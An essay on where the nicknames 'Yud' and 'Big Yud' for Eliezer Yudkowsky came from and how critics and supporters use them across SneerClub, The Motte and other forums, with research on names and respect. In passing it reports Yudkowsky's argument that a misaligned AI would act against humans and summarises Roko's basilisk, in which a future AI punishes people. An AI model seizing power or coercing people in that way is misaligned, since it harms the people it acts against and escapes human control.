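# The nicknames "Yud" and "Big Yud" for Eliezer Yudkowsky

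## Who is "Yud", and where did the names come from?

"Yud" and "Big Yud" are nicknames for Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979), an American writer and AI researcher best known for arguing that AI smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. People use the names mainly on forums and social media, usually without explaining who they refer to.

Yudkowsky did not attend high school or college. In July 2000, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, he and others set up the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. In February 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum about better reasoning, seeding it with his earlier blog posts. The people and websites that grew up around it are called the rationalist community. From 2010 to 2015 he published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in installments,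 a fan fiction in which Harry tries to understand magic through science. With Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 bestseller. He argues that an AI able to improve its own design could soon far exceed human intelligence, and that nobody yet knows how to give such a system goals that are safe for people. In his view, an AI with the wrong goals would have reason to act against humans, who would by then be unable to stop it.

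The argument has made him known well beyond his own forum. In 2023 he wrote a piece for *Time* magazine calling for a total halt to AI development. According to a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the piece helped bring the subject to the mainstream. A reporter later asked President Biden about AI safety at a press briefing.

### How the names are formed

"Yud" is a clipping, a word made by shortening a longer one. It keeps only the first syllable of "Yudkowsky", much as "prof" keeps only the start of "professor". Both short forms leave out the stressed syllable, which in "Yudkowsky" is "kow". "Yud" is the distinctive part of the surname, since very few surnames begin that way and plenty end in "-kowsky" or "-kowski".

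The spelling of "Yudkowsky" doesn't show how to pronounce the first vowel. In 1996, a member of the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of life extension, AI and other future technology, asked whether the surname was pronounced "yuhd-cow-skee" or "yood-kawv-skee". Yudkowsky, then 17, chose the first in *Re: Eliezer?* (1996). Both spellings had a break after the first syllable, where the nickname later cut the surname, but only to show the pronunciation.

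"Yuhd" could still rhyme with "mud". The guide on LessWrong is clearer because it matches the whole name to the vowels and stresses of "jelly-messer would-cows-ski", which makes "Yud" rhyme with "would". Wikipedia's editors changed their pronunciation key between 2024 and 2026, and the March 2026 copy has "yuud-KOW-skee", with the same vowel as LessWrong's. Neither guide covers the nickname, so a reader who has only seen it in writing could easily rhyme it with "mud".

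"Big" is harder to pin down because it can elevate a person, as in "the big boss", or belittle one, as in "you big baby". In front of a clipped surname, it can mark the bearer as the leading figure in some circle, tease him for acting like it, or do both. A reader therefore has to judge the speaker's tone from the rest of the sentence.

### What people called him before "Yud"

If the nickname had started among people who knew Yudkowsky, the Extropians list is one place it might have first appeared. He posted there as a teenager, members joked about him freely, and in August 2000 they spent days discussing his name.

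He began that discussion himself. Yudkowsky, in *Re: Reintroduction* (2000), wrote that he was thinking of switching to his middle name or to something new, such as "Ben Abard", which he liked for being short, easy to spell and near the start of the alphabet. One reason was that his current name was "so hard to pronounce". The other was a wish to outrun the posts he had made at fourteen. (He has since found another way to do that. On his website Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to have the same name.)

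If "Yud" had been in use, the replies would have been a natural place for somebody to propose it. John Clark told him to keep his name because an unusual one is an advantage, and cited a singer who became successful only after renaming himself Engelbert Humperdinck. Vita-More, in *RE: Eliezer's Name* (2000), mostly agreed, but suggested that he might rearrange the letters into something striking. She called him "Eli". The subject index of the Extropians archive for that month, which covers 1,633 messages, includes "Eli is thinking about getting a new name", "Eliezer's Name", "HUMOR: Eliezer in the mass media", and a thread of anagrams whose subject line misspells the surname as "Yudkowski". No subject line uses "Yud" as a nickname, but subject lines are a small sample of what people wrote, and the nickname could still appear in the body of a message.

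Later jokes on the list were also affectionate plays on his first name. In September 2000 a member, John Grigg, proposed that believers in the singularity, the idea that smarter-than-human intelligence will transform the world, should call themselves "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky, in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* (2000), told him to wash out his mouth with soap and wrote, "This is not a cult." That December several members pretended to be Yudkowsky. "It's Eliezer all the way down," one of them wrote, and Yudkowsky replied with a list of the alleged Eliezers, himself included. Emlyn, in *Re: HUMOR Eliezer* (2000), then accused Yudkowsky of stealing the identity.

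Yudkowsky created SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, and its first email was sent in February 2000. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* describes him as often annoyed there by people who, in his view, could not reason properly. His annoyance could have led them to give him a nickname, but no example of "Yud" from SL4 has surfaced.

### "Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts"

LessWrong's best-known jokes about its founder appear under his full name rather than a clipping. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts*, a post by the user steven0461, borrows the format of "Chuck Norris facts", internet jokes that credit the action star with impossible feats, but makes the feats mathematical or philosophical. In one, Yudkowsky's favorite food is "printouts of Rice's theorem", a result about the limits of what one program can determine about another. In another, he answers the phone if you dial Chaitin's Omega, a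 number that no computer can calculate in full.

All twenty jokes in the original post use his full name. The format partly requires this, because the comedy depends on solemnly repeating a celebrity's name. One reader even added a joke about the name itself, that saying it three times aloud "prevents anything magical from happening". The list's omission of "Yud" is therefore weak evidence that LessWrong's members did not know the nickname. The comments are better evidence, because people there were arguing in their ordinary voices. They wrote "Eliezer" and "Yudkowsky", and one used his initials, in "EY Facts".

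Some of that argument was about whether the jokes harmed Yudkowsky. A commenter called Vaniver thought it indecent for him to have such a list on his own site, where it supported talk of a personality cult. steven0461 offered to add a disclaimer calling the post "mindless nerd amusement, not worship or mockery", or to take it down. The post stayed up, and affection for it lasted. In his 2014 retrospective, *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong*, the prominent rationalist blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the time before the "Facts" "must have been very sad to live in".

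An undated parody on the forum also uses the full surname. Its title begins *Harry Yudkowsky and the Methods of*, after the fan fiction. A commenter called its first paragraph "a blast of memes" and recognized all of them but didn't understand every one. A piece with so many in-jokes could have included "Yud" too, if the name was then current.

### The first signs of the clipping

On the mailing lists, most people who joked about Yudkowsky also corresponded with him. His fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, brought in readers who talked about him but knew him only as an author, and some of them disliked the book.

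One was the pseudonymous Tumblr critic su3su2u1, who gave the story 1.5 stars out of 5 in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*. su3su2u1 treated its hero as a stand-in for the author and named him "Hariezer Yudotter". The first name blends Harry with Eliezer, and the surname joins the "Yud" of Yudkowsky to the "otter" of Potter, shortening Yudkowsky the same way the nickname does. The tone is mocking, and partly self-mocking, since su3su2u1 admitted that "Hariezer" was not nearly as clever as it had seemed.

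su3su2u1 wrote the overall review while drinking a whisky opened when the novelist Terry Pratchett died in March 2015, the month the serial ended. "Yudotter" appears in separate notes on the second chapter, which are undated in the surviving archive. By Rice's timeline, su3su2u1 deleted the Tumblr account soon after February 2016, so the word is older than that. "Yudotter" is close to "Yud" but doesn't count as a use of it, because it names a character. In the overall review, su3su2u1 calls the author "Yudkowsky". Anyone blending "Yudkowsky" with "Potter" would also probably have cut "Yudkowsky" at about that point, whether or not "Yud" already existed as a name.

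No known dated example of either nickname is from before 2015. Most of the surviving early examples are connected to SneerClub, a Reddit forum for mocking the rationalist community, which opened on 28 August 2015. LessWrong's *Sneer Club*, an undated wiki page, introduces a long quotation in the forum's sidebar as the "'Big Yud' comment". In the quotation, Yudkowsky describes "Sneer Clubs", groups that gather to pick on a chosen target, and the forum's name seems to come from this description. The page must date from 2016 or later, because it wrongly gives 2016 as the year the forum started. The writer uses a flat tone, puts "Big Yud" in quotation marks as one does with somebody else's phrase, and saw no need to explain it to LessWrong's readers.

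Members of SneerClub use both names in the thread *Where did this sub come from?* One recalls discovering that on LessWrong "Big Yud simply recycled a concept" from psychology and gave it new jargon, and a few lines later recommends looking up the "run-ins Yud had" with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci. The tone is scornful both times. The two names mean the same thing, and the writer just shortens the name after first using it. At least two other members use one or the other. The thread has no date either, but one member replies that the events behind the forum's founding happened "a couple years ago", which suggests 2017 or 2018.

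### Who coined them?

No source identifies who coined the nicknames. Rice's timeline is detailed enough to give the day someone registered the lesswrong.com domain, but its list of missing items includes "Big Yud stuff, e.g. its origin". The next item on the list is when rationalists began calling themselves "rats".

Circumstantial evidence points to Reddit as the source of the names. According to the LessWrong wiki page, SneerClub's founders seem to have come from r/badphilosophy, a forum for ridiculing poor philosophical arguments. This fits with the reply in the SneerClub thread, which said that Yudkowsky and LessWrong had been regular subjects on several such forums and that SneerClub gathered the material in one place. People who regularly mocked Yudkowsky would have had a use for a short name, and would have brought it with them to the new forum. However, the case lacks a dated r/badphilosophy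 post containing either name.

It also depends on which records survive. SneerClub's threads are preserved in a public archive. LessWrong had a live chat channel by April 2009, and short names can easily start in chat rooms but are less likely to be preserved there. Early Twitter, the comedy forum Something Awful, the fan-fiction boards and SL4 are other plausible origins. An old message from any of these could move the first known use back by years, so the current lack of known uses before 2015 does not show that usage began then.

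Several people may have come up with "Yud" independently, some fondly and some not. That seems more likely than the nickname spreading from a single joke, because the surname is long, Yudkowsky himself found it hard to pronounce, and the first syllable is the obvious part to keep. "Big Yud" is more distinctive, so a single source is more plausible, but the evidence does not point to one.

By the time of the SneerClub thread, members were using both names without explanation and nobody asked who was meant, so the names were common on that forum within two or three years of its founding. Wider use came later. In December 2023, a poster on The Motte, a debate forum with roots in the readership of Alexander's blog, asked for alternatives to an AI newsletter they found too gloomy. In *Small-Scale Question Sunday for December 17*, the poster preferred sources "unaffiliated with the Yud cathedral".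 By then, "Yud" could refer to a school of opinion as well as to the man.

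## Who uses the names, and in what tone?

Most of the early examples come from SneerClub, whose members use both names with scorn. But at least one person who largely accepts Yudkowsky's argument about AI has also called him "Big Yud," and Yudkowsky himself put "Yud" in the handle of his second X account.

### SneerClub's sidebar

The Reddit forum SneerClub took its name from an insult Yudkowsky aimed at other groups. In a comment, he tried to explain why Dark Lord Potter, a forum for dark and gritty Harry Potter fan fiction, disliked *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He guessed that the forum's members considered themselves an elite and felt threatened when an outsider's story won praise from mainstream authors. He also guessed that RationalWiki, a sarcastic wiki written by skeptics, had started as "a Sneer Club targeted on homeopathy" and then branched out into subjects like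 quantum mechanics. He called the people in such groups bullies. SneerClub's founders put the comment in their sidebar.

The sidebar comment that LessWrong's wiki calls the "'Big Yud' comment" doesn't contain the nickname, either in the wiki's copy or in the one that a user of The Motte pasted into *Small-Scale Question Sunday for November 20, 2022* (2022). The wiki also quotes a sidebar slogan, "producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky since 2015", which uses the full surname. A heading or link reading "Big Yud" could have been lost when people copied the text, but it's more likely that whoever wrote the wiki entry had picked up the phrase from SneerClub's members.

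People disagree about how seriously to take the sidebar. The user who pasted it into The Motte thought the members were happy to be exactly the people Yudkowsky described, and someone replied with surprise that they were "so self aware". A SneerClub moderator, arguing with LessWrong users on their own site in 2021 or later, insisted that the sidebar was sarcastic. The moderator was rude to them but used Yudkowsky's full name, writing "an Eliezer Yudkowsky comment". When a newcomer to SneerClub asked for a plainer sidebar, a regular answered that working out how it applied was a rite of passage. Nobody explains the nickname there either, which fits that attitude.

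### What the members call him

In the thread about SneerClub's origins, from 2017 or 2018, people explained how they had come to dislike the rationalists. A visitor started it by asking how SneerClub differed from the readers of Scott Alexander's blog, whom the visitor had discovered a few months before.

The member who wrote both "Big Yud" and "Yud" was a former psychology student who had enjoyed LessWrong at first. Another, from a working-class European background, had heard of LessWrong after moving to the United States for graduate school. This member felt out of place among Silicon Valley libertarians and believed SneerClub had started mostly to make fun of "Big Yud's cult". A third, a self-described cynic, was on SneerClub for the jokes, "punching at Yud, Scott and whichever future AI is reading this".

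All three are scornful, but their scorn doesn't come from the nickname. The thread's first reply makes the same accusation using the surname, "the Yudkowsky cult", and in a later thread a computer scientist expresses "disgust for Yudkowsky and his ilk". "Cult" and "disgust" would be just as insulting with any name. The most matter-of-fact reply, about the forums that SneerClub grew out of, also uses the surname.

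The cynic's "Scott" is Scott Alexander. SneerClub's members use his first name without being his friends, and "Yud" may be no more than the equivalent short form for a man with a longer surname. When they want a name that is itself a joke, they can distort one, as a post on the group's later forum does by calling Alexander "Scoot", whereas "Yud" is the first syllable of "Yudkowsky" unchanged.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described SneerClub without adopting its vocabulary. He had just come across the forum when he wrote *Not the critic who counts*, and found it devoted to sneering at anyone who said something nice about nerds or Silicon Valley. His list of its typical targets uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's full name.

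### Critics in 2026

SneerClub also has a forum on awful.systems, whose rules discourage debate unless it is amusing. By 2026 people there were using "Yud" as an everyday name for Yudkowsky. On 15 April, CinnasVerses (2026) discussed his views on who should be held responsible if Claude Mythos, an Anthropic AI model, caused a disaster. CinnasVerses began the post, "Yud says so much, and its often so confusing", and suggested that many of Yudkowsky's followers did not know his main messages. On 11 May a user called lurker agreed, and added that rationalists who respond to "Yud" often start by giving their own interpretation of what he meant. The criticism of his writing is harsh, but both users use "Yud" only to identify him.

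Both posters also use Yudkowsky's surname. On the forum's front page in April 2026, CinnasVerses writes "Yud" in a post about the guests at an upcoming rationalist event and "Yudkowsky" in another post, and lurker uses the surname too. Another person writes "yud" without a capital.

His critics occasionally use the nickname while giving him some credit. One, writing in late 2025 or after, doubted that "Yud" had any martial-arts training when he wrote his comparisons to the swordsman Musashi, but thought he could have been a good novelist or science writer if he had put in the effort. Another collected links for people who wanted to mock his fan fiction, HPMoR. The links use "Yudkowsky", but the critic ends with a question that opens with "Yud poured a lot of himself into writing HPMoR", and grants that he thought he was doing something important. The question's tone is closer to curiosity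 than contempt.

None of these posts uses "Big Yud". "Yud" may have become the usual nickname among Yudkowsky's critics, or the pattern may be chance, since there are only a few posts.

The nickname has also appeared in writing for readers who had no reason to know it. SE Gyges, a critic who writes a newsletter about AI, attacked the AI safety movement in a thread on the social network Bluesky on 16 September 2026. Gyges (2026) introduced Yudkowsky as "Eliezer Yudkowsky ('Yud')" and called him just "Yud" in the posts that followed. SneerClub's members hadn't introduced the nickname this way. When Gyges published a newsletter version on 23 October, the matching sentence was only "This is Eliezer Yudkowsky." The argument was equally hostile in both versions. Gyges may have thought the nickname too informal for an essay, or simply unnecessary.

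### Did RationalWiki spread them?

RationalWiki made fun of Yudkowsky at length, and SneerClub's members sent newcomers to its articles for explanations. If those articles had called him "Yud", many readers would have learned the name there.

RationalWiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* is disrespectful, but in a copy from March 2021 the body of the article calls him "Yudkowsky", not "Yud" or "Big Yud". It labels his photograph as his "meat suit" from before he uploaded his mind into a quantum computer, and it says his community considers him the smartest two-legged being ever to walk the planet. It also uses "Hariezer", su3su2u1's name for the hero of Yudkowsky's fan fiction.

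The companion article, *LessWrong*, contains more praise and uses neither nickname in its body. It is split into "The good", "The meh" and "The bad", and describes Yudkowsky's explanation of Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, as interesting and well written.

Even a sarcastic wiki article is supposed to sound like an encyclopedia. RationalWiki's editors may have written more informally on the talk pages, where they argued about the articles' content, and they may have added the nicknames to the articles after March 2021. But SneerClub was using both names by 2018, so these two articles probably didn't popularize them.

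### The Motte

The clearest friendly example is from The Motte. In *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023), a user "mostly convinced of Big Yud's doomerism" criticized Yudkowsky's interview on *EconTalk*, a podcast hosted by the economist Russ Roberts. When Roberts asked why AI would kill everyone, Yudkowsky asked Roberts to say why it wouldn't, so that he could pick the answer apart. The user, who wanted Yudkowsky to win people over, called this a "train wreck" and advised him to prepare a five-minute explanation without jargon. The user thought an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had gone much better because Patel knew more about the subject.

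"Big Yud" is affectionate here, or at least familiar, and a little teasing. It comes just before a long complaint, but the complaint is about a bad interview by somebody on the user's own side. In the same post, the user calls Yudkowsky "EY" when hoping that he reads the forum, and misspells his surname as "Yudkowski".

The replies were less friendly. One user jokingly wondered whether a hostile AI might promote an embarrassing spokesman to discredit its opponents. Another asked whether anyone had proved that "Yud" wasn't a robot sent back from 2095. The conversation then turned to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment first posted on LessWrong in 2010, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. One hostile user said that you had to be "conditioned by Yud" to take the threat seriously. Another user, explaining the idea to a confused reader, mentioned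 "Yud's anti-death values" in passing. The second comment is neutral in tone, but both writers use the name in the same way.

The thread also includes the terms "Yuddites" for his followers and "Yuddism" for his theory. "Yuddites" looks like a pun on "Luddites", the nineteenth-century workers who smashed machines, and "Yuddism" sounds a lot like "Buddhism". If both puns are deliberate, they need different pronunciations of "Yud". "Yuddites" rhymes with "Luddites" only if "Yud" rhymes with "mud", while "Yuddism" works with the vowel Yudkowsky uses.

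The user who wrote "Yuddism" was working through a serious puzzle, though the word may sound like a sneer at a religion. If every advanced civilization builds an AI that destroys it and then spreads through space, why hasn't one of those AIs reached us? The user first counted our survival as weak evidence against Yuddism, then reasoned that only a civilization that developed early would still be around to ask the question, so Yuddism might predict an emptier universe than expected. The user does express annoyance with Yudkowsky, but next to his proper name, in the phrase "if you believe (sigh) Yudkowsky".

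The Motte's users pasted in SneerClub's sidebar and joked about how many upvotes a rumor about Yudkowsky would earn there, so they could have learned the nicknames from SneerClub. But both forums drew people from the discussions around Alexander's blog, and The Motte's users could have brought the nicknames from there instead. The posts don't show which.

Users of The Motte don't always use the nicknames, even in informal discussion. In *Small-Scale Question Sunday for January 4, 2026* (2026), someone asked what everyone thought of Eliezer Yudkowsky, describing him as "technically a grandfather of this community". One person called him the greatest living philosopher. Another ranked Alexander and the economist David Friedman above him, and a third had saved 18 LessWrong quotations from Yudkowsky over the years and 10 from Alexander. The admirers and the doubters all used his real name, though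 the question had used it first, which probably influenced the replies.

### Yudkowsky's own "Yud"

Yudkowsky's second account on X is called @allTheYud. It is unclear when he opened it, so the handle can't be used to date his acceptance of the nickname, and no dated remark by him about being called "Yud" has surfaced. The handle is still good evidence that he at least tolerates the name, since people don't usually name an account after something they can't stand being called.

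He may have chosen the name to make it less hurtful when his critics use it, much as SneerClub took its own name from his insult. Or he may have found it convenient, since it is short and easy to spell, as he had wanted his new name to be in 2000. "All the Yud" could also mean that the account carries everything he has to say, which would suit a second account, though this is a guess from the wording.

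His use of the name doesn't tell us how other people on X mean it. A supporter of AI regulation could type "Yud" fondly and an opponent could type it with contempt, but we would need dated examples from both sides to say how often either happens. That comparison is still missing, and X is harder to search than an archived forum.

### Has the tone changed?

The names seem to get friendlier over time, but the change in tone could come entirely from a difference between two forums. The examples from 2017 or 2018 are scornful, and nearly all the early ones are from a forum set up to mock Yudkowsky, where a fond "Big Yud" would have been out of place. In May 2023, somebody who agrees with him uses one of the names on The Motte, which has a wider range of opinion. Its users were arguing about him soon after his *Time* piece had made him better known.

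The May 2023 thread is better evidence because it shows the different tones together, on one forum in one week. A supporter, a hostile critic and somebody explaining an idea all use a form of the nickname, and nobody objects or asks what it means. Posts on awful.systems and Bluesky in 2026 are still scornful. So friendly and hostile uses have coexisted since at least 2023, and may have for much longer if his friends were saying "Yud" in unarchived chat rooms.

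## Does the nickname show what a speaker thinks about AI risk?

Friends and critics both say "Yud", so the nickname can't prove what a speaker thinks about AI risk, but it might still be a clue. Someone who writes "Big Yud" instead of the neutral "Yudkowsky" seems to be belittling him on purpose. People don't usually belittle a thinker whose main conclusion they accept, especially when that conclusion is that everyone will probably die, so the writer probably rejects his argument.

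Someone who reasons this way infers the speaker's attitude towards Yudkowsky from the nickname, then infers the speaker's view of his argument from that attitude, and either inference can be wrong.

### Where the reasoning can fail

The name a speaker uses for Yudkowsky doesn't reliably show whether they agree with him about AI risk. A nickname can be fond, or just quick to type. In The Motte's thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023*, the user who called him "Big Yud" was on his side. Another user called him "Eliezer", as a friend would, but considered his argument "unscientific" and thought people tolerated it because he seems so smart. A third, "fully tired of AI doomerism", called him "EY", as did the user who had called him "Big Yud".

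A writer who plainly dislikes Yudkowsky may still think he is right about AI risk. Supporters may be annoyed with him if they think he presents a good case badly. Someone could also love his fan fiction and his essays on reasoning but think he is wrong about AI.

Dislike of Yudkowsky would be better evidence of disagreement if people usually judged him by his ideas. One participant in *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism*, a LessWrong discussion about a critical post by a former fan, expected that most people with an opinion of him had judged his ideas before judging him as a person. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since he is an author and most of his readers have never met him. If it's right, contempt for him usually begins with something he wrote. But he has written about far more than AI, and a reader who came to dislike him over his views on animal consciousness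 might still accept his views on extinction.

### Research on names and respect

Nobody seems to have studied how people use "Yud". The closest research is about politicians. In *Not My President*, Van den Berg, Korfhage and colleagues (2019) collected 4,002 English-language tweets from the summer of 2017 that mentioned the presidents of six countries, including the United States, France and Russia. Seven people rated each tweet as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) by answering the question "How would a supporter of President X feel about this tweet?"

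The researchers were testing two opposite predictions. If people mainly use formal names to acknowledge status, formal names should be more common in supportive tweets. If they mainly use informal names to express closeness, supportive tweets should be the informal ones. The results favored status:

| Form of name | Example | Tweets | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Donald | 148 | −0.63 |
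| Surname | Trump | 2,161 | −0.52 |
| Full name | Donald Trump | 780 | −0.21 |
| Title and surname | President Trump | 486 | −0.02 |
| Title and full name | President Donald Trump | 427 | +0.14 |

The correlation between formality and rating was .32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The trend is clear across thousands of tweets, but somebody judging a single tweet by the name in it would often be wrong.

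The trend is also weakest in the comparison most relevant to "Yud". Yudkowsky has no title to leave out, so a forum user is mostly choosing between his surname and something shorter. The study's nearest comparison is between a president's surname and his first name, the only two forms whose ratings did not differ significantly, though there may have been too few first-name tweets to detect a difference. The ratings also partly reflect the names themselves, because van den Berg and colleagues wanted raters to be free to score "President Trump visits France" differently from "Trump visits France". Some of the correlation may therefore come from how raters expected a supporter to react to the name rather than from anything else the writer revealed.

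The link also depends on who is writing. *Doctor Who?* (van den Berg, Korfhage and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on German politicians with doctorates, scored the names in 1,904 tweets from 0 for a bare surname to 3 for "Dr." with a full name. The overall correlation was .38, slightly higher than in English. But average formality rose from 0.60 in hostile tweets to 1.86 in supportive ones among users who were probably right-wing, and only from 0.92 to 1.26 among those who were probably left-wing. The researchers guessed users' politics from which politicians they praised and attacked, which is a crude method. However, the left-wing gap was again much smaller in a check on 296 more tweets, for which people judged each user's politics.

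They connect the difference to the left's weaker attachment to hierarchy. People on a forum where most users have pseudonyms and call Scott Alexander "Scott" might care even less about formality. If so, an informal name there would be even weaker evidence of disrespect.

Dropping part of a name can make a person seem more important. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Stav Atir on How Gender Influences the Way We Refer to Kamala* (2024), Atir and Melissa Ferguson found that speakers on news talk shows were more than twice as likely to use a bare surname for a man as for a woman. They also found that people judged fictional researchers identified by surname alone to be better known than those identified by full name, although a bare surname is less formal. "Yud" could have a similar effect, since a person has to be fairly well known to go by one syllable. But a reader can think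 Yudkowsky is famous without thinking he is right, and most people who see "Yud" on a forum already have an opinion of him, whereas the study's respondents had no prior opinion of the fictional researchers.

Research on clippings is more closely related to "Yud", which is a shortened surname, though it concerns ordinary words. *Meaning differences between English clippings and their source words* (Hilpert, Correia Saavedra and Rains, 2023) compared 50 clippings, such as "prof", "lab" and "limo", with the full words, using 100 examples of each from a large collection of American English. The clippings tended to appear in more personal language, where speakers refer to themselves and their listeners. This fits an older idea among linguists that people clip words for things they know well when their listeners know them too. For example, a doctor who uses clipped medical terms with a nurse shows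 that they share expertise, and may make the patient feel excluded.

On this account, a person who writes "Yud" shows familiarity with Yudkowsky and the forums that discuss him. Critics and followers who have spent years on those forums are equally familiar with him, so the nickname may be a better sign of whether someone is a regular or a newcomer than of whether they accept his argument. Hilpert and colleagues also note that some clippings, such as "fridge", have become so common that they no longer seem to mark a group. The same may be true of "Yud" on forums where everybody uses it.

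### A worked example

The more often one side uses the nickname compared with the other, the more a reader can infer from it about a speaker's view of AI risk. The numbers in this example are invented.

On a hypothetical forum, half the writers reject Yudkowsky's argument about AI risk and half accept it, and both groups mention him equally often. Those who reject it use the nickname in 40% of the posts that name him, and those who accept it do so in 20%. In 200 posts that name him, 100 from each group, the nickname would appear in 40 posts by people who reject the argument and 20 by people who accept it. A reader who sees the nickname in a post should therefore raise the chance that its writer rejects the argument from 50% to 67% (40 of 60).

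The odds that someone who uses the nickname rejects the argument are the odds of rejection on that forum multiplied by the ratio between the two rates of use. Here the odds start at 1 to 1 and the ratio is 40 to 20, so they become 2 to 1. Seeing "Yudkowsky" is slight evidence in the opposite direction, because 60 of the 140 posts without the nickname, or 43%, come from people who reject the argument.

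On a hypothetical forum, 95% of writers reject the argument and both sides use the nickname in 40% of their posts about him. Out of 100 such posts, the nickname would appear in 38 by people who reject the argument and 2 by people who accept it. A post that uses it would therefore have a 95% chance (38 in 40) of coming from someone who rejects the argument, the same as any other post about him. A reader who infers from "Yud" that the writer rejects the argument will usually be right, but only because most writers there do.

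The mistake is just as easy to make on a friendly forum. If 10% of its writers reject the argument, and the nickname is again used by 40% of those who reject it and 20% of the rest, then a writer who uses it has only an 18% chance of rejecting the argument, and most people using it there would still agree with him.

After the first "Yud" in a post, further uses add little evidence about the writer's views on AI risk, because a writer who is in the habit of using the nickname will probably use it throughout.

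The real rates are unknown. To estimate them for one forum, somebody would have to collect a fair sample of posts about Yudkowsky, including those that use his surname, and judge each writer's view of the argument without seeing which name the writer used for him.

### Better clues

The forum is usually a better clue to a speaker's views than the nickname, as the hostile example suggests. But it is only a starting point, and it helps little on a forum as divided as The Motte.

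The words around the name show more about the tone than the name itself does. Van den Berg and colleagues quote a tweet about "the wonderful democratic Paradise of President Erdogan!", which is obviously sarcastic even though it uses his title and only compliments. In one of their German examples, a writer tells a politician, "You are revolting, Dr. Weidel". Similarly, a speaker can use an informal nickname while praising someone.

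It also helps to check whether the writer uses other names for him. Someone who always writes "Yud" may mean nothing by it, but a switch could be deliberate, so it matters what the writer was saying at that point. The Motte's supporter used three names in one post, and they don't line up with praise and blame as one might expect. The supporter wrote "Big Yud" when declaring agreement with Yudkowsky, and the neutral "EY" in the harshest line, that he must have seemed a crank to anybody new to him.

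Tone can still mislead a reader about the argument. A bleak, angry post might come from somebody who thinks Yudkowsky is right and is frightened. The most direct evidence is what the writer says about the argument itself. One comment in the same thread never mentions Yudkowsky, but it shows the writer's position much more clearly than a nickname could. The user compared warnings about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence is reason enough to believe. The user contrasted them with warnings about asteroids, where scientists can look for specific objects on a collision course and test ways of deflecting them. The user thought AI's critics had offered nothing so specific, and had stopped taking them seriously.

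A post like this also gives reasons, so a reader can tell which part of the argument the writer disputes. "Accept" and "reject" are crude categories. Someone may agree that advanced AI could kill everyone but think this is much less likely than Yudkowsky does, or agree about the danger but oppose a total halt to development.

### Is the nickname a personal attack?

People who object to the nickname can say that it makes Yudkowsky's argument about AI risk easier to dismiss. He has explained his reasons at length, so critics could answer them. Calling him "Big Yud" instead invites readers to laugh at him, and they may not notice that his reasons have gone unanswered. The nickname is also a familiar joke on some forums, so newcomers may come to see him as ridiculous before they learn what he thinks.

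However, short names are ordinary for public figures. *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit* (2022) covers about 13.8 million references to politicians in Reddit comments. Users referred to male politicians by surname about 70% of the time, by full name 17% and by first name 2%. The remaining 11% or so combines nicknames, pseudonyms and misspellings, so nicknames alone must be rarer than that, but Yudkowsky is hardly the only public figure to get one. Van den Berg and colleagues mention another example, "Vlad" for Vladimir Putin. Yudkowsky also uses "Yud" in his own handle, @allTheYud, which makes it hard to call the short form insulting in itself. "Big Yud" is easier to object to because "Big" only adds tone.

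It is an open question whether the nickname makes readers take the argument less seriously. The tweet studies found that informal names and hostility occur together, which doesn't show that the names change anyone's mind. Researchers could test this by showing one group a post that says "Yudkowsky" and another group the same post with "Big Yud", then asking both what they thought of the argument.

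Until somebody runs one, the reply seems stronger, at least for plain "Yud". A writer who mocks Yudkowsky but gives a reason has still made an argument, and spelling out his surname wouldn't improve a post that gives no reason. In The Motte's thread, the joke about "Yud" being a robot contains no objection to his views. But the hostile user who wrote "conditioned by Yud" also objected to Roko's basilisk, asking why anybody should care if an AI tortures a simulation of them. Another user replied that the AI could just as easily torture the real person, and they then argued about whether the threat depends on simulations.
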